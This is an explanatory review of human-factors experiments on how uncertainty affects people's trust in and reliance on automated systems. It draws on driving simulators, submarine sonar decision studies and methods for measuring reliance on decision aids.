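# Uncertainty and trust in automated systems: what the human-factors experiments found

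## What uncertainty, trust and reliance mean

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, ask when people trust a machine that senses, advises, decides or acts in their place, when they use it, and whether they use it at the right moments. Much of the early work concerned aircraft, ships and industrial plants, and later studies added cars, spacecraft and decision-support software. Experiments can measure uncertainty, trust and use separately. The field's common expectation, which is plausible, combines all three: people who are unsure about a decision will trust the machine less and use it less.

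Suppose a driver is on a motorway in thick fog and can see perhaps 40 metres ahead. The car keeps its own lane and speed, and a display shows an estimated gap of 90 metres to the next vehicle. The driver can leave the car in control and accept its estimate, or take the wheel and rely on their own limited view of the road.

The equipment in the car is *automation*, or an automated system, which is a machine that does some of the sensing, advising, deciding or acting that a person would otherwise do. "Autonomous" is narrower: *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) notes that NASA reserves "autonomy" for the capacity to achieve goals independently of external control.

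The driver's *uncertainty* is imperfect knowledge of what lies ahead and of what will happen if they brake or don't. Part of it is *epistemic*, which means it comes from missing information and a clearer view or a better sensor would reduce it. Another part is *outcome uncertainty*, also called aleatoric uncertainty, which no forecaster could remove. An example that comes close is whether a tyre on the lorry ahead will burst in the next ten seconds. The driver may also meet ambiguity, such as a grey shape that could be a lorry or a bridge, or conflict, such as a camera and a radar that give different distances.

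### Why trust needs uncertainty

The most widely used definition of trust in a machine comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be another person or a machine. Vulnerability means that the person stands to lose something if the agent fails.

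Trust hardly matters on a clear day, when the driver can compare the displayed gap with the road, but it matters in fog, when the driver cannot check. Lee and See make the same point about organisations, where trust tends to matter less in stable workplaces with fixed procedures and more where nobody can supervise directly. They also report one explanation for why 501 Americans in a survey were more trusting of other people in general than 1,136 Japanese, which is that long mutual commitments in Japan remove much of the uncertainty from dealings between people and so reduce the need for trust.

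So uncertainty is a condition for trust and also a suspected cause of its loss. These ideas are compatible, because the first concerns how much trust matters and the second how much of it people have. But together they make trust ratings harder to compare. A driver who can plainly see the gap in sunshine may be giving little more than an opinion about the car's accuracy, while in fog the same driver is rating their willingness to depend on the car without checking it.

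### An attitude and a behaviour

*Reliance* is the behaviour of using or following the system, whatever the person thinks of it. For the driver in the fog, it means leaving the car in control. Lee and See say reliance is often a matter of degree, since a driver can leave the automation on while keeping a foot over the brake.

To distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, they borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The driver has read that the car's radar works in fog (a belief), feels that the car will cope (trust), means to leave it on (an intention) and does so (reliance). The sequence can break at several points. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance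 also depends on *self-confidence*, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system. A driver who has little confidence in the car may still leave it on because they have even less confidence in their own eyesight. Hobbs and colleagues report that very busy operators are likely to rely on an automated assistant even when they do not trust it.

Researchers disagree about how to separate trust from reliance. Some define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and a few equate it with the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See object that this would confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other influences on behaviour. Experiments support their objection. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily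 depend on it more; the correlation was, on average, quite low. In a separate analysis of experiments that varied *reliability*, which is how often the system is right, they found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

A recent US Army experiment shows such a gap. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators did four simulated cockpit tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. Automation was available for every task and was 70 per cent reliable in some trials and 90 per cent in others. The aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust technology beforehand and another on their trust in this system after each trial, while the software logged how long they kept the automation on. Neither questionnaire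 predicted that time. Nor did the automation's reliability, even though each extra ten per cent of use went with about one more point on the task score. The kind of task and how hard the aviators felt they were working did predict how long they used it.

Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, and five minutes may be too short to notice the difference between 70 and 90 per cent. The result is more convincing alongside Patton and Wickens's review than it would be alone. *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of how people use a robot's pointing gestures, also found that trust scores were unrelated to how far participants used the gestures. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists findings on both sides. One was a strong match between ratings and behaviour. Another, from an experiment with a question-answering bot, was a mismatch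 so large that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

Surveys can overstate the link between trust and reliance. Rehman (2026), in *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, surveyed 345 adults and found that trust strongly predicted their intention to rely on such systems. But intention comes one step before behaviour in Ajzen and Fishbein's sequence. Participants reported both their trust and their intention in the same questionnaire, and Rehman did not observe them using any system.

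### Calibration, overuse and underuse

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability, which in most experiments means its reliability. People tend to overuse a system they trust too much (often called "misuse" in the research literature) and underuse one they trust too little ("disuse"). Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

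Whether a loss of trust is a fault depends on calibration, the match between trust and what the system can do. When fog blinds a car's cameras, the driver is right to start doubting the car. But if the car measures distance by a radar that works as well in fog as in sunshine, the same doubt is a mistake, and acting on it could be dangerous. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for trust that follows such changes from moment to moment. This is hard to achieve, because the driver has to know how fog affects the sensors as well as the view. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complain in *Trust in automated vehicles* that some researchers still aim for as much trust as possible, whatever the technology.

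### What exactly is uncertain

When a driver is in an automated car in fog, "uncertainty" could refer to the world, the car's estimate of it, or the car's next action. The world is uncertain because the driver does not know where the next vehicle is. The estimate is uncertain because the display may read 90 metres when the true gap is 60 or 120. The car's next action is uncertain if the driver cannot tell whether it will brake, hold its speed or hand back control.

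These kinds of uncertainty can occur separately. In fog, a driver may be unable to see the road ahead while a car with good radar has an estimate accurate to a metre. On an empty road in bright sun, the driver may know everything relevant about the surroundings and still not know why the car has just slowed down. *Remotely seeing is believing* attributes this last kind of uncertainty to users' incomplete knowledge of a system's intent and capabilities. Designers can also change what the driver knows about the estimate without improving visibility, by having the display read "90 metres, give or take 30". This is *uncertainty disclosure*, in which the system shows its user how uncertain its output is, in words, numbers or graphics.

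All of this is separate from the *stakes*, which are what is lost if the decision is wrong. The driver in fog may be as unsure of the gap at walking pace as at 130 kilometres an hour, but has far less to lose. The word "risk" obscures this difference because its standard definition combines the probability of harm with its severity. Hobbs and colleagues reproduce a US military risk table that rates both a frequent event with negligible consequences and an improbable catastrophe as "medium". If people trusted a machine less at "medium risk", we could not tell whether the uncertainty or the stakes had reduced their trust.

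This problem occurs in real experiments. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator with automation that let them watch videos on the motorway. One drive took place in sunshine with a highly reliable system. The next was the high-risk drive, which added heavy rain, poor visibility, four slight swerves towards the lane marking, and a warning that half the participant's payment depended on how well the drive went, though everyone was eventually paid in full. On the high-risk drive, people reported lower trust, watched the road more and took manual control more often.

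Trust and reliance both fell in the high-risk drive, as commonly expected. But the rain reduced visibility, the swerves gave drivers a reason to doubt what the car would do next, and the money raised the stakes. The high-risk drive also always came second. Changing several things at once was reasonable for Ebinger and colleagues, who had set out to study risk. Their result is suggestive at most about the narrower question of what uncertainty does, because any one of the changes might have produced the effect on its own.

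### Where uncertainty sits among the sources of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted the influences on trust in automation into three layers, which Walker and colleagues explain for driving. *Dispositional trust* is a person's stable tendency to trust automation in general, and it varies with age, culture and personality. *Situational trust* is trust at a particular moment, and it depends on factors such as weather, light, road conditions and the driver's self-confidence. *Learned trust* comes first from what the driver has heard about the system and then from using it. Uncertainty in the decision at hand belongs to the situational layer, so a driver whose disposition and experience haven't changed may still trust the same car less in fog.

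Walker and colleagues consider the blurry boundary between the situational and learned layers a weakness of the model. What happens to a driver in one patch of fog becomes part of what that driver knows about the car. Walker and colleagues describe an on-road study in which 15 people read the manual for an adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and then drove with it ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first session and levelled off by the fifth. Drivers forgot limitations they had read about but never encountered on the road. Someone who has used such a car only in good weather could therefore enter fog with high learned trust, having forgotten what the manual said about fog.

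If a driver's trust in an automated car falls in fog, the driver may be reacting to the fog or may have learned something lasting about the car. One way to tell is to ask about trust again in clear weather. If it recovers at once, the drop was probably situational.

### Two versions of the claim

The claim that uncertainty puts people off machines combines two claims, that uncertainty lowers trust and that it lowers reliance. If both are true, a driver in thickening fog would become less convinced that the car will help, which is a loss of trust. The driver would also become more likely to switch the automation off, or to ignore the number on the display and judge by eye, which is a loss of reliance.

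Evidence that uncertainty lowers trust in a machine does not show that it also lowers reliance. Fog that makes a driver doubt the car also makes it harder for the driver to take over, so someone who trusts the automation less than an hour ago may still have good reason to leave it on. Reliance depends on how the machine compares with the person, and uncertainty can weaken the case for both. A clean test would vary the uncertainty, hold the stakes and the machine's reliability fixed, and measure people's trust in the machine separately from their use of it.

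## Kirschenbaum on how automation hides and creates uncertainty

Submarine officers cannot see other vessels underwater, so a computer estimates where each one is, and an officer decides whether the estimate is good enough to act on. Susan Kirschenbaum, an engineering psychologist at the US Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island, published studies of such decisions from the early 1990s onwards. She examined where the uncertainty in a machine's answer comes from and what experienced people do about it. Her experiments did not measure trust, so they bear on it only indirectly.

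### Why passive sonar leaves the position open

A submarine crew that wants to stay hidden uses passive sonar, which only picks up the noise that others make. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. This usually gives a more accurate position but also reveals the submarine, as Prouty (2007) explains in *Displaying Uncertainty*, a master's thesis that Kirschenbaum co-supervised.

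Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, describe the resulting problem as mathematically underdetermined. The crew knows only a noise's bearing (the direction it comes from) and the time it arrived, but needs the course, speed and range of whatever made it. Submariners call the other vessel a *contact* and an estimate of its course, speed and range a *solution*.

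Listening longer does not by itself tell the crew how far away the contact is. Suppose the submarine and the contact both move in straight lines at constant speed. A second vessel that was always on the same bearing as the contact but twice as far away would also be moving in a straight line at constant speed, and the sonar would record the same bearings for both. To tell them apart, the submarine has to turn or change speed. The more distant vessel could then stay on the measured bearings only by changing its own motion at the same instant. That coincidence is unlikely, so the crew can start to rule that vessel out.

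A few such manoeuvres usually narrow the solutions down. Much of the uncertainty is epistemic, because better data would reduce it. But manoeuvres take time, so waiting for more data helps at first and later does harm, because the contact may turn, move out of range or hear the submarine.

One technician picks the contact out of the background noise, and another uses various algorithms to compute solutions. The officer of the deck steers the submarine and judges when a solution is accurate enough for the task, which may be avoiding a collision or firing a torpedo. This officer is in much the same position as the driver looking at a displayed gap of 90 metres, but can't check the solution by looking outside.

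### Observation, processing and reporting

In *Uncertainty and Automation*, a paper for a 2002 symposium in Warsaw, Kirschenbaum sorted uncertainty by whether it enters during observation, processing or reporting. Passive sonar has a lot of uncertainty at all three stages.

Uncertainty of *observation* is already in the data when they reach the machine. Sound bends, scatters and reflects as it passes through water of varying temperature, pressure and saltiness, so a noise may not come from exactly the direction the hydrophones detect. Kirschenbaum and colleagues compare the result to a reflection in a fun-house mirror.

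*Processing* adds more uncertainty, because every algorithm that turns bearings into a solution has its own statistical errors and depends on assumptions that may be wrong. There are many of these algorithms, and the crew often cannot tell which will work best in a given situation.

In the *reporting* stage, the result reaches the person who has to use it. A table of solutions has room for only the most likely few, so an officer who reads it does not see the rest. People also report results to each other. In the procedure Prouty describes, a plotting team gives the executive officer its solution and a level of confidence. The executive officer combines this solution with those from other stations and passes a single best one to the captain. Each step can lose information about how uncertain the original estimate was.

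Kirschenbaum's collaborators later used a similar division. In *Detecting and Resolving Informational Uncertainty in Complex Domains*, Schunn, Wong and colleagues (2007) list physical causes of uncertainty such as measurement error, computational causes such as the side effects of averaging, and visual causes such as a graph that leaves out a relevant dimension. These three groups correspond closely to observation, processing and reporting. They add a fourth group, causes in the user's own head, such as a memory slip or an earlier mistake in procedure. Schunn and Trafton later compiled longer taxonomies after hundreds of hours of watching scientists analyse data.

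Dividing uncertainty by stage helps to interpret a loss of trust. An officer who doubts a solution because the sea is noisy might doubt any other method just as much. If the doubt comes from the choice of algorithm, it concerns the machine itself, and the officer has a reason to prefer another machine. A trust rating could be the same in both cases.

### Masking, amplifying and inducing

Kirschenbaum argued in the same paper that automation does more than pass uncertainty along. It can mask uncertainty, amplify it or induce it.

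A screen masks uncertainty when it displays one range to the nearest metre without showing that ranges half or twice as long would fit the data nearly as well. Prouty cites an experiment by Andre and Cutler (1998) in which participants who had no visual sign of the uncertainty seemed to forget that there was any. Masking can therefore produce trust that the system has not earned, and the officer may feel certain even though the uncertainty is as great as before.

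Amplification happens when a calculation turns a small error in the data into a large error in the answer. Range estimation does this by its nature. Suppose a submarine changes its speed across the line of sight by an amount Δv. The rate at which the contact's bearing drifts then changes by some amount Δω, and over a short interval the range R is approximately

R = Δv / Δω

with Δω in radians per unit of time. Take a change of 5 metres per second and a contact 20 kilometres away. The drift should change by about 0.86 degrees per minute. If noise makes the measured change too small by 0.4 degrees per minute, the formula gives a range of 37 kilometres. If the measured change is too large by the same amount, the range comes out at 14 kilometres. For a contact only 10 kilometres away, the same errors give ranges of 13 and 8 kilometres. The arithmetic is correct in every case. The trouble is that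 it divides by a small number, so the error grows with distance and is worse on the long side. Real systems combine many measurements and do better than this, but range remains the least certain part of a solution.

Induced uncertainty is uncertainty that the automation itself creates. A crew with five algorithms may get five ranges for one contact, and must then work out which algorithm to trust as well as where the contact is. A driver faces a similar problem when the car slows down on an empty, sunlit road and the driver cannot tell why.

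Kirschenbaum's scheme gives a reason to expect these effects to influence trust differently, although she did not set out to test that. Uncertainty presumably lowers trust only if the user notices it. Masking would then keep trust too high, while induced uncertainty, which users can hardly miss, would lower it. An amplified error could do either, depending on whether the screen shows the spread of possible answers.

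In the Warsaw paper, Kirschenbaum assumed that users reject all of a system's later output once it has behaved unexpectedly. She did not test this, so the assumption is not evidence that uncertainty reduces reliance. Prouty cites some evidence for a related idea from Lerch and Prietula (1989), who found that people lost confidence in an automated financial adviser after it gave poor advice. Prouty reports that most users then stopped using it. However, poor advice is not the same as unexpected behaviour, since a system can also surprise its users by being right.

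### What experts do about it

In 2002, Kirschenbaum reported evidence on where people look for information. Expert submariners consulted raw and computed data about equally, while novices and "journeymen" (people with intermediate experience) relied more on the computed data. She also described how weather forecasters compared the several computer models of the atmosphere available to them.

In an article published by the Naval Submarine League, a researcher who had studied submariners from the Newport centre for 18 years writes that experts look at raw data to confirm interpretations made by the automation or a more junior person. The researcher warns that a system that offers only processed results limits what an expert can contribute.

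The article also describes how selective an expert's trust can be. An experienced officer may know that one crew member's reports are dependable, that another has been awake for 22 hours, that a piece of equipment has a fault, and that the person at one of the plots is standing their first watch there. The officer gives each source a different weight, which might change the next night. This is close to what Lee and See mean by well-calibrated trust, although the article offers it as an illustration, without measurements.

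Officers also check the computer with mental arithmetic. Prouty mentions navy "mental gym" courses, where students practise the standard formulas against the clock and without a calculator. Kirschenbaum and colleagues quote two remarks of the kind this practice produces. In one, the speaker finds the computed range to be "about what I expect from my mental calculation". In the other, the speaker thinks the contact is closer than the system's solution indicates and heading in the opposite direction.

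So people who know very well that a solution is uncertain seem to check it and keep using it. This evidence about reliance goes against the simple version of the claim, in which uncertainty makes people abandon the machine. But an officer can look at a computed solution without following it, and one who divides attention equally between two sources may still let one of them settle every disagreement. It is also unclear whether awareness of uncertainty caused the difference between experts and novices. Novices may have avoided the raw sonar data only because they are hard to read, however much they doubted the computer.

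Schunn and colleagues recorded 17 forecasting students and 6 military forecasters with more than ten years' experience each, who thought aloud while preparing forecasts. In 82 moments, a forecaster voiced uncertainty about some information and then worked to resolve it. The most common trigger was a contradiction between two sources. The researchers coded every step the forecasters took next, and did the same for 31 such moments among scientists running the Mars Exploration Rovers. Typical steps were to look at more data, correct a source for a known bias, or reason from knowledge of the subject. Declaring data unreliable or problematic, the closest category to rejecting a source, made up less than 3 per cent of the steps.

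That figure probably understates rejection. The researchers counted only moments when someone expressed doubt and then tried to resolve it, so they would have missed a forecaster who had silently stopped looking at a particular model. The experienced forecasters also examined additional data less than the students did, relying more on what they knew about weather and on moving and reshaping weather patterns in their minds. An expert may be checking the machine against memory, which an observer who logs screen use would miss.

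### Words or an ellipse

Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, compared two ways a system could show experts how uncertain a solution is. Sixteen experienced submarine officers played the commander in eight simulated scenarios and estimated the range to a contact. The system showed the uncertainty either in words or as an ellipse on the plot that marked where the contact probably was. The experimenters also varied the amount of uncertainty by using two levels of ocean noise and changing whether the environmental information was properly modelled.

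The ellipse improved range estimates only when the noise was high and the environment was properly modelled. This makes sense because there is less uncertainty to convey when the noise is low, and the ellipse may be misleading when the model of the ocean is wrong. Kirschenbaum and Arruda found no reliable differences in the officers' confidence.

Kirschenbaum's own 2002 account reports the advantage of graphics more broadly than the original abstract does, and the 2014 article states that the ellipse significantly improved accuracy without mentioning either condition. The original, narrower version is the one to rely on. It is also more interesting for trust, because it suggests that a picture of uncertainty is only as good as the model behind it. If the model is bad, a neat ellipse again hides the uncertainty it was meant to show.

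The experiment came fairly close to the clean test described earlier, since it varied uncertainty itself. But it measured accuracy and confidence rather than trust. An officer who has worked out the range independently, for instance, can be confident in a range estimate while distrusting the computer.

Prouty reviews other researchers' work on the ellipse. Brolese (2005) tested five versions, each with a different probability of containing the contact, and found that the 95 per cent ellipse gave the best range estimates overall. For judgements of proximity, however, Brolese and Huf (2006) reported that a smaller ellipse with a 50 per cent chance of containing the contact led to more correct decisions than the 95 per cent one, which was the only kind that Australian submarines displayed.

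In the 2005 study, participants who saw the 95 per cent ellipse had to set limits on the contact's range, and the true range fell within their limits only about 60 per cent of the time. If the ellipses were accurate, copying their near and far edges would have captured the true range at least 95 per cent of the time, so participants evidently set narrower limits. People can accept a machine's estimate and still discount the uncertainty shown with it. Later experiments on uncertainty disclosure examine this more directly.

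Prouty's own experiment tested whether rank and role changed how people read the ellipse. Ten commanding or executive officers, ten department heads and ten fire control technicians each worked through four scenarios. The groups' range estimates did not differ significantly in accuracy, but with only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

### The representation match hypothesis

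Kirschenbaum and her colleagues proposed the *representation match hypothesis* to explain why ellipses might work better than words. According to this hypothesis, people perform better when a display shows uncertainty in the same general format as the main variable in the problem. If the question is where something is, the display should show the uncertainty as an area on a map. If the question is when something will happen, it should show the uncertainty in terms of time, and if the task is a calculation, as a number.

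The proposed explanation is that an ellipse saves mental effort. An officer who reads in a table that the range lies between 8 and 13 kilometres has to turn those figures into a region of sea and hold it in mind alongside what the plot shows. The researchers first conjectured that the display should match the user's mental picture, but nobody can inspect that picture, so they settled for matching the structure of the problem.

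The hypothesis is more specific than a general preference for graphics. Kirschenbaum and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahan and others (1998) in which people predicted when a ship would reach a pier. An animation that moved faster or more widely when uncertainty was greater helped people under the most difficult conditions, while spatial and numerical displays did not. The hypothesis also allows that numbers may be preferable in some spatial settings, such as when people need only the distance between two points.

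The 2014 article reports the main test. Sixteen lieutenants who taught at the US Submarine School took part, and fifteen finished. The researchers classed seven as experts, because they taught tactics or other skills the task required, and eight as non-experts, because they taught other subjects such as navigation. All fifteen were qualified to serve as officer of the deck, so the non-experts had years of naval experience but less practice at this particular job.

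Each officer worked through two scenarios on a simulated combat system, one with each version of the display. The tabular version listed alternative solutions as numbers, while the spatial version drew them on the map and other plots. In both, the system recommended a best solution and the officer manoeuvred the submarine to improve it. The officer had to announce when the solution was good enough to hit the contact with a torpedo. The torpedo had its own sonar, so the solution did not need to be perfect, and the researchers scored each attempt as a hit or a miss.

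Officers hit the target 80 per cent of the time with the spatial display and 62 per cent of the time with the table. Nearly all of the difference came from the non-experts. With the spatial display, non-experts hit the target 75 per cent of the time, not far below the experts' 84 per cent. The experts did equally well with either display. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggest that experts are practised enough to work with whatever they get.

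The officers also thought aloud, and the researchers took remarks that went beyond what was on the screen as a sign of mental effort. These made up 31 per cent of remarks with the table and 27 per cent with the spatial display. The difference is small but in the predicted direction.

However, the statistics in the article are hard to reconcile. Fifteen officers with two scenarios each make 30 attempts, but the article counts 27 hits and 10 misses, 37 in total. An ordinary chi-squared test on hit rates of 80 and 62 per cent over 30 attempts gives a value a little over 1, below the usual significance threshold of 3.84, but the article reports 6.5. For the comparison of experts with non-experts, the article reports a value of 3.82 and a probability below 0.02, but that value corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. The discussion also describes performance as faster with the spatial display,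 but the average times, 582 seconds against 695, did not differ significantly.

The experiment also has a design problem, which the researchers acknowledge. One of the spatial plots graded every possible solution, while the table had room for only the most likely ones, so the spatial display differed in how much information it gave as well as in format. The hypothesis is plausible and fits the earlier work, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

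The experiment is also limited as a test of how uncertainty affects reliance, because every officer saw some display of uncertainty. Submarine systems had shown it for at least 25 years, and the researchers judged that a version without it would have made no sense to these participants. The officers also could not do without the computer. The closest thing to a measure of reliance is how long they waited before accepting a solution, but that depends on both their willingness to rely on the machine and their skill at manoeuvring.

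### More uncertainty for students and for submariners

Loft, Morrell and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance*, later ran two experiments on track management, the job of keeping an up-to-date picture of all the contacts around a submarine. University students did a simulated version in a laboratory, and expert submariners did it on a real combat system. In both experiments the researchers varied how uncertain the contacts' locations were, rather than the format of the display. They also interrupted people with questions to test their situation awareness, or their grasp of what was going on around them.

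Greater uncertainty increased the students' workload and moderately impaired their awareness and performance. It had no effect on the experts' awareness or on the accuracy of the picture they compiled. The experts took an average of 20 seconds to accept a question from the researchers, compared with about 2 seconds for the students, and those who took longer tended to have more accurate pictures.

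Together with the 2014 result, this suggests that experience protects people from some of the effects of uncertainty. It also suggests caution about experiments that use only students, as much research on trust in automation does. But the two groups differed in equipment and setting as well as experience, and any effect among specialists may have gone undetected partly because so few are available to test. Loft and colleagues measured awareness, workload and performance, so their results do not show whether either group trusted the system less when locations were uncertain.

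### What the submarine studies measured

Susan Kirschenbaum's experiments measured accuracy, speed, confidence and which data people used. None of these directly measures trust in the machine, and it would be a mistake to infer trust from performance. In *Cognitive GOMS for Submarine Experts*, she, Gray and Ehret analysed the thought processes of six expert officers as they located an enemy submarine. The Naval Submarine League article describes an experiment in which officers tried out a new kind of information. It made their solutions more accurate but did not change how soon they fired. When asked afterwards what it might be good for, the officers said they expected it to help them fire sooner but not to improve accuracy. Because they misjudged how the information helped them, their trust in it might have had little to do with its benefits.

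A different Kirschenbaum did study trust in technology. Alan Kirschenbaum, Mariani and colleagues (2012), in *Trusting technology*, surveyed employees at eight European airports and found that trust in security technology was linked to whether they complied with security rules. The survey was part of a larger project on airport security that also used observation and interviews. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of that project, up to 40 per cent of employees bent, broke or ignored the rules, and staff judged three-quarters of potential security problems to be false alarms. False alarms are a source of uncertainty, but the field survey did not vary how uncertain decisions were, so it cannot show how uncertainty affects trust or compliance.

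## How experiments vary uncertainty and measure reliance

Unlike Kirschenbaum's submarine studies, most experiments on reliance use novices and fairly simple tasks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that tested whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices. A typical participant sorts images or estimates quantities with advice from an aid. The researcher sets how uncertain the task is and how often the aid is right, then records what the participant does with the advice.

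### Four ways to make a decision uncertain

Leaving the stakes aside, researchers have changed at least four different things under the name of uncertainty.

- The spread of outcomes. In a stock-ordering task, for example, customer demand can swing more widely from one round to the next. Every forecast then misses by more, whoever makes it.
- Noise in the evidence. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, showed people 300 moving dots and asked whether the dots that moved together were going left or right. On easy trials 20 or 25 per cent moved together, and on hard trials only 1 or 2 per cent. This made the participants less accurate but left the aid as accurate as before.
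- The aid's reliability. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time. The evidence that people see for themselves can stay the same.
- The confidence the aid reports. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, used an aid that put its confidence in the presence of a target at 25, 50 or 75 per cent. This changes what the user knows about a single piece of advice.

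### Asking people how much they trust the aid

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most cited trust questionnaire in 2000, according to *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023). People rate twelve statements about a particular system on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive, and others express trust, such as that it is dependable. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve.

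Trust scores from different experiments are comparable only if the questions were the same, and often they weren't. Patton cites a review that counted more than 30 ways of measuring trust. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have used and altered a popular trust scale, warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) cautions that surveys written to measure trust in people or conventional automation may miss what matters when a machine works as a member of a team.

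Testing whether uncertainty lowers trust requires a questionnaire sensitive enough to detect a drop. If ratings are the same in clear and noisy conditions, trust may have stayed the same, or the questionnaire may have missed a difference. One way to check is to see whether the same questionnaire can distinguish a good aid from a poor one.

The timing of trust ratings can also spoil the comparison. In one of Patton's experiments, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty and could choose whether to use an automated aid. They used the aid to different extents at the easiest and hardest levels. But they rated their trust and self-confidence only once, at the end, so Patton could not tell whether either had changed with difficulty.

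The low correlation between trust and use that Patton and Wickens reported comes from Patton's dissertation, which lists 25 correlations between trust ratings and use of an aid. They average 0.15, so differences in trust account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in use. The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest comes from a study of six people, which also produced a correlation of −0.16.

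Most of these figures compare different people, who may use a rating scale differently, so one person's 5 may express as much trust as another's 6. The average may therefore understate how closely each person's use of the automation follows their own trust in it.

### Recording what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is *agreement*, the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the aid's. But people can agree with an aid they have ignored. Suppose a person is right 69 per cent of the time on a two-way choice and the aid 84 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. Even if the person never looked at the aid, their answers would match on 63 per cent of trials. If poor visibility cut the person's accuracy to 60 per cent, agreement would fall to 57 per cent. Uncertainty would seem to have reduced reliance, even though the person never relied on the aid.

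To avoid this, most researchers have participants answer alone first, then show them the advice and let them revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed. It lets researchers measure *switching*, which is how often people abandon their first answer after seeing the advice.

The rate of switching can also mislead unless researchers calculate it as a share of initial disagreements. In the same example, the poorer visibility raises disagreement from 37 to 43 per cent of trials. A person who switched to the aid's answer in half of the disagreements under both conditions would switch on more trials when visibility was poorer, without being any more willing to follow the aid.

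Switching rates also don't measure whether people were right to follow the aid. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that do take this into account, both introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of correct advice that people accept after starting with a wrong answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that people reject after starting with the right answer. For example, a person might disagree with the aid in 40 cases, with the aid right in 30 and the person right in 10. If the person switches in 15 of the 30 and keeps their answer in 8 of the 10, the scores are 0.5 and 0.8. This person rejects most of the wrong advice but accepts only half of the correct advice.

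For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 400, receives the advice 500 and settles on 430. The person has moved 30 of the 100 units towards the advice, so the weight is 30/100 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

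The formula can give extreme weights because it divides by the difference between the advice and the first estimate, which may be small. With a first estimate of 400, advice of 410 and a final estimate of 430 would give a weight of 3. If the advice matched the first estimate exactly, the weight would be undefined, although the match might have made the person much more confident. Averaging the weights can also hide differences between people. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone compromised, or from one in which half the people ignored the advice and the other half copied it.

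*Delegation* means handing over a task, often before seeing what the machine will do with it. Researchers can record how often people delegate, or how long they leave the automation on, as in the US Army experiment with aviators. Asking for advice is a milder form of delegation. In the second experiment by Liang and colleagues, people could press a key to get a recommendation after a one-second delay, and could then overrule it. The request shows what they expected from the aid before seeing its answer.

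### Alarms and silence

Warning systems need a finer distinction, which Patton takes from Meyer (2004). *Compliance* means acting on an alarm, as when a driver brakes because the car beeps. *Reliance*, in this narrower sense, means assuming all is well when there is no alarm, as when a driver looks away from the road because the car is silent.

False alarms mainly damage compliance, since people respond slowly or stop responding, while missed dangers mainly damage reliance, because people can no longer assume that silence means safety. If a manufacturer made a car's warnings more sensitive in fog, compliance could therefore fall while reliance rose, as drivers might take each beep less seriously but feel safer between beeps. A single measure of how much drivers use the system could miss both changes.

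Spain and Bliss's experiment shows that compliance can be hard to interpret. Forty-one students searched simulated radar images for enemy targets. Each image appeared for one second, and then an aid reported its level of confidence that the image contained a target. Spain and Bliss counted every "target" answer as compliance. With clear images, students answered "target" on about 18 of 24 trials when the aid reported 75 per cent confidence, and on about 8 of 24 when it reported 25 per cent.

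But targets were present on 75 per cent of the high-confidence trials and 25 per cent of the low-confidence ones, so students with good eyesight could have produced much of that pattern without the aid. On trials with no target, though, wrong "target" answers rose from 26 to 63 per cent as the aid's stated confidence went up, so the aid did influence the students.

Students also gave more "target" answers when the images were poor. (The paper's two overall averages show the opposite, but they appear to have been swapped, since the results for each condition support the text.) On trials without any aid, false alarms rose from 36 per cent with clear images to 57 per cent with poor ones, so poor images evidently made students readier to report a target even without advice. The increase in "target" answers is therefore not clear evidence that uncertainty made them more compliant.

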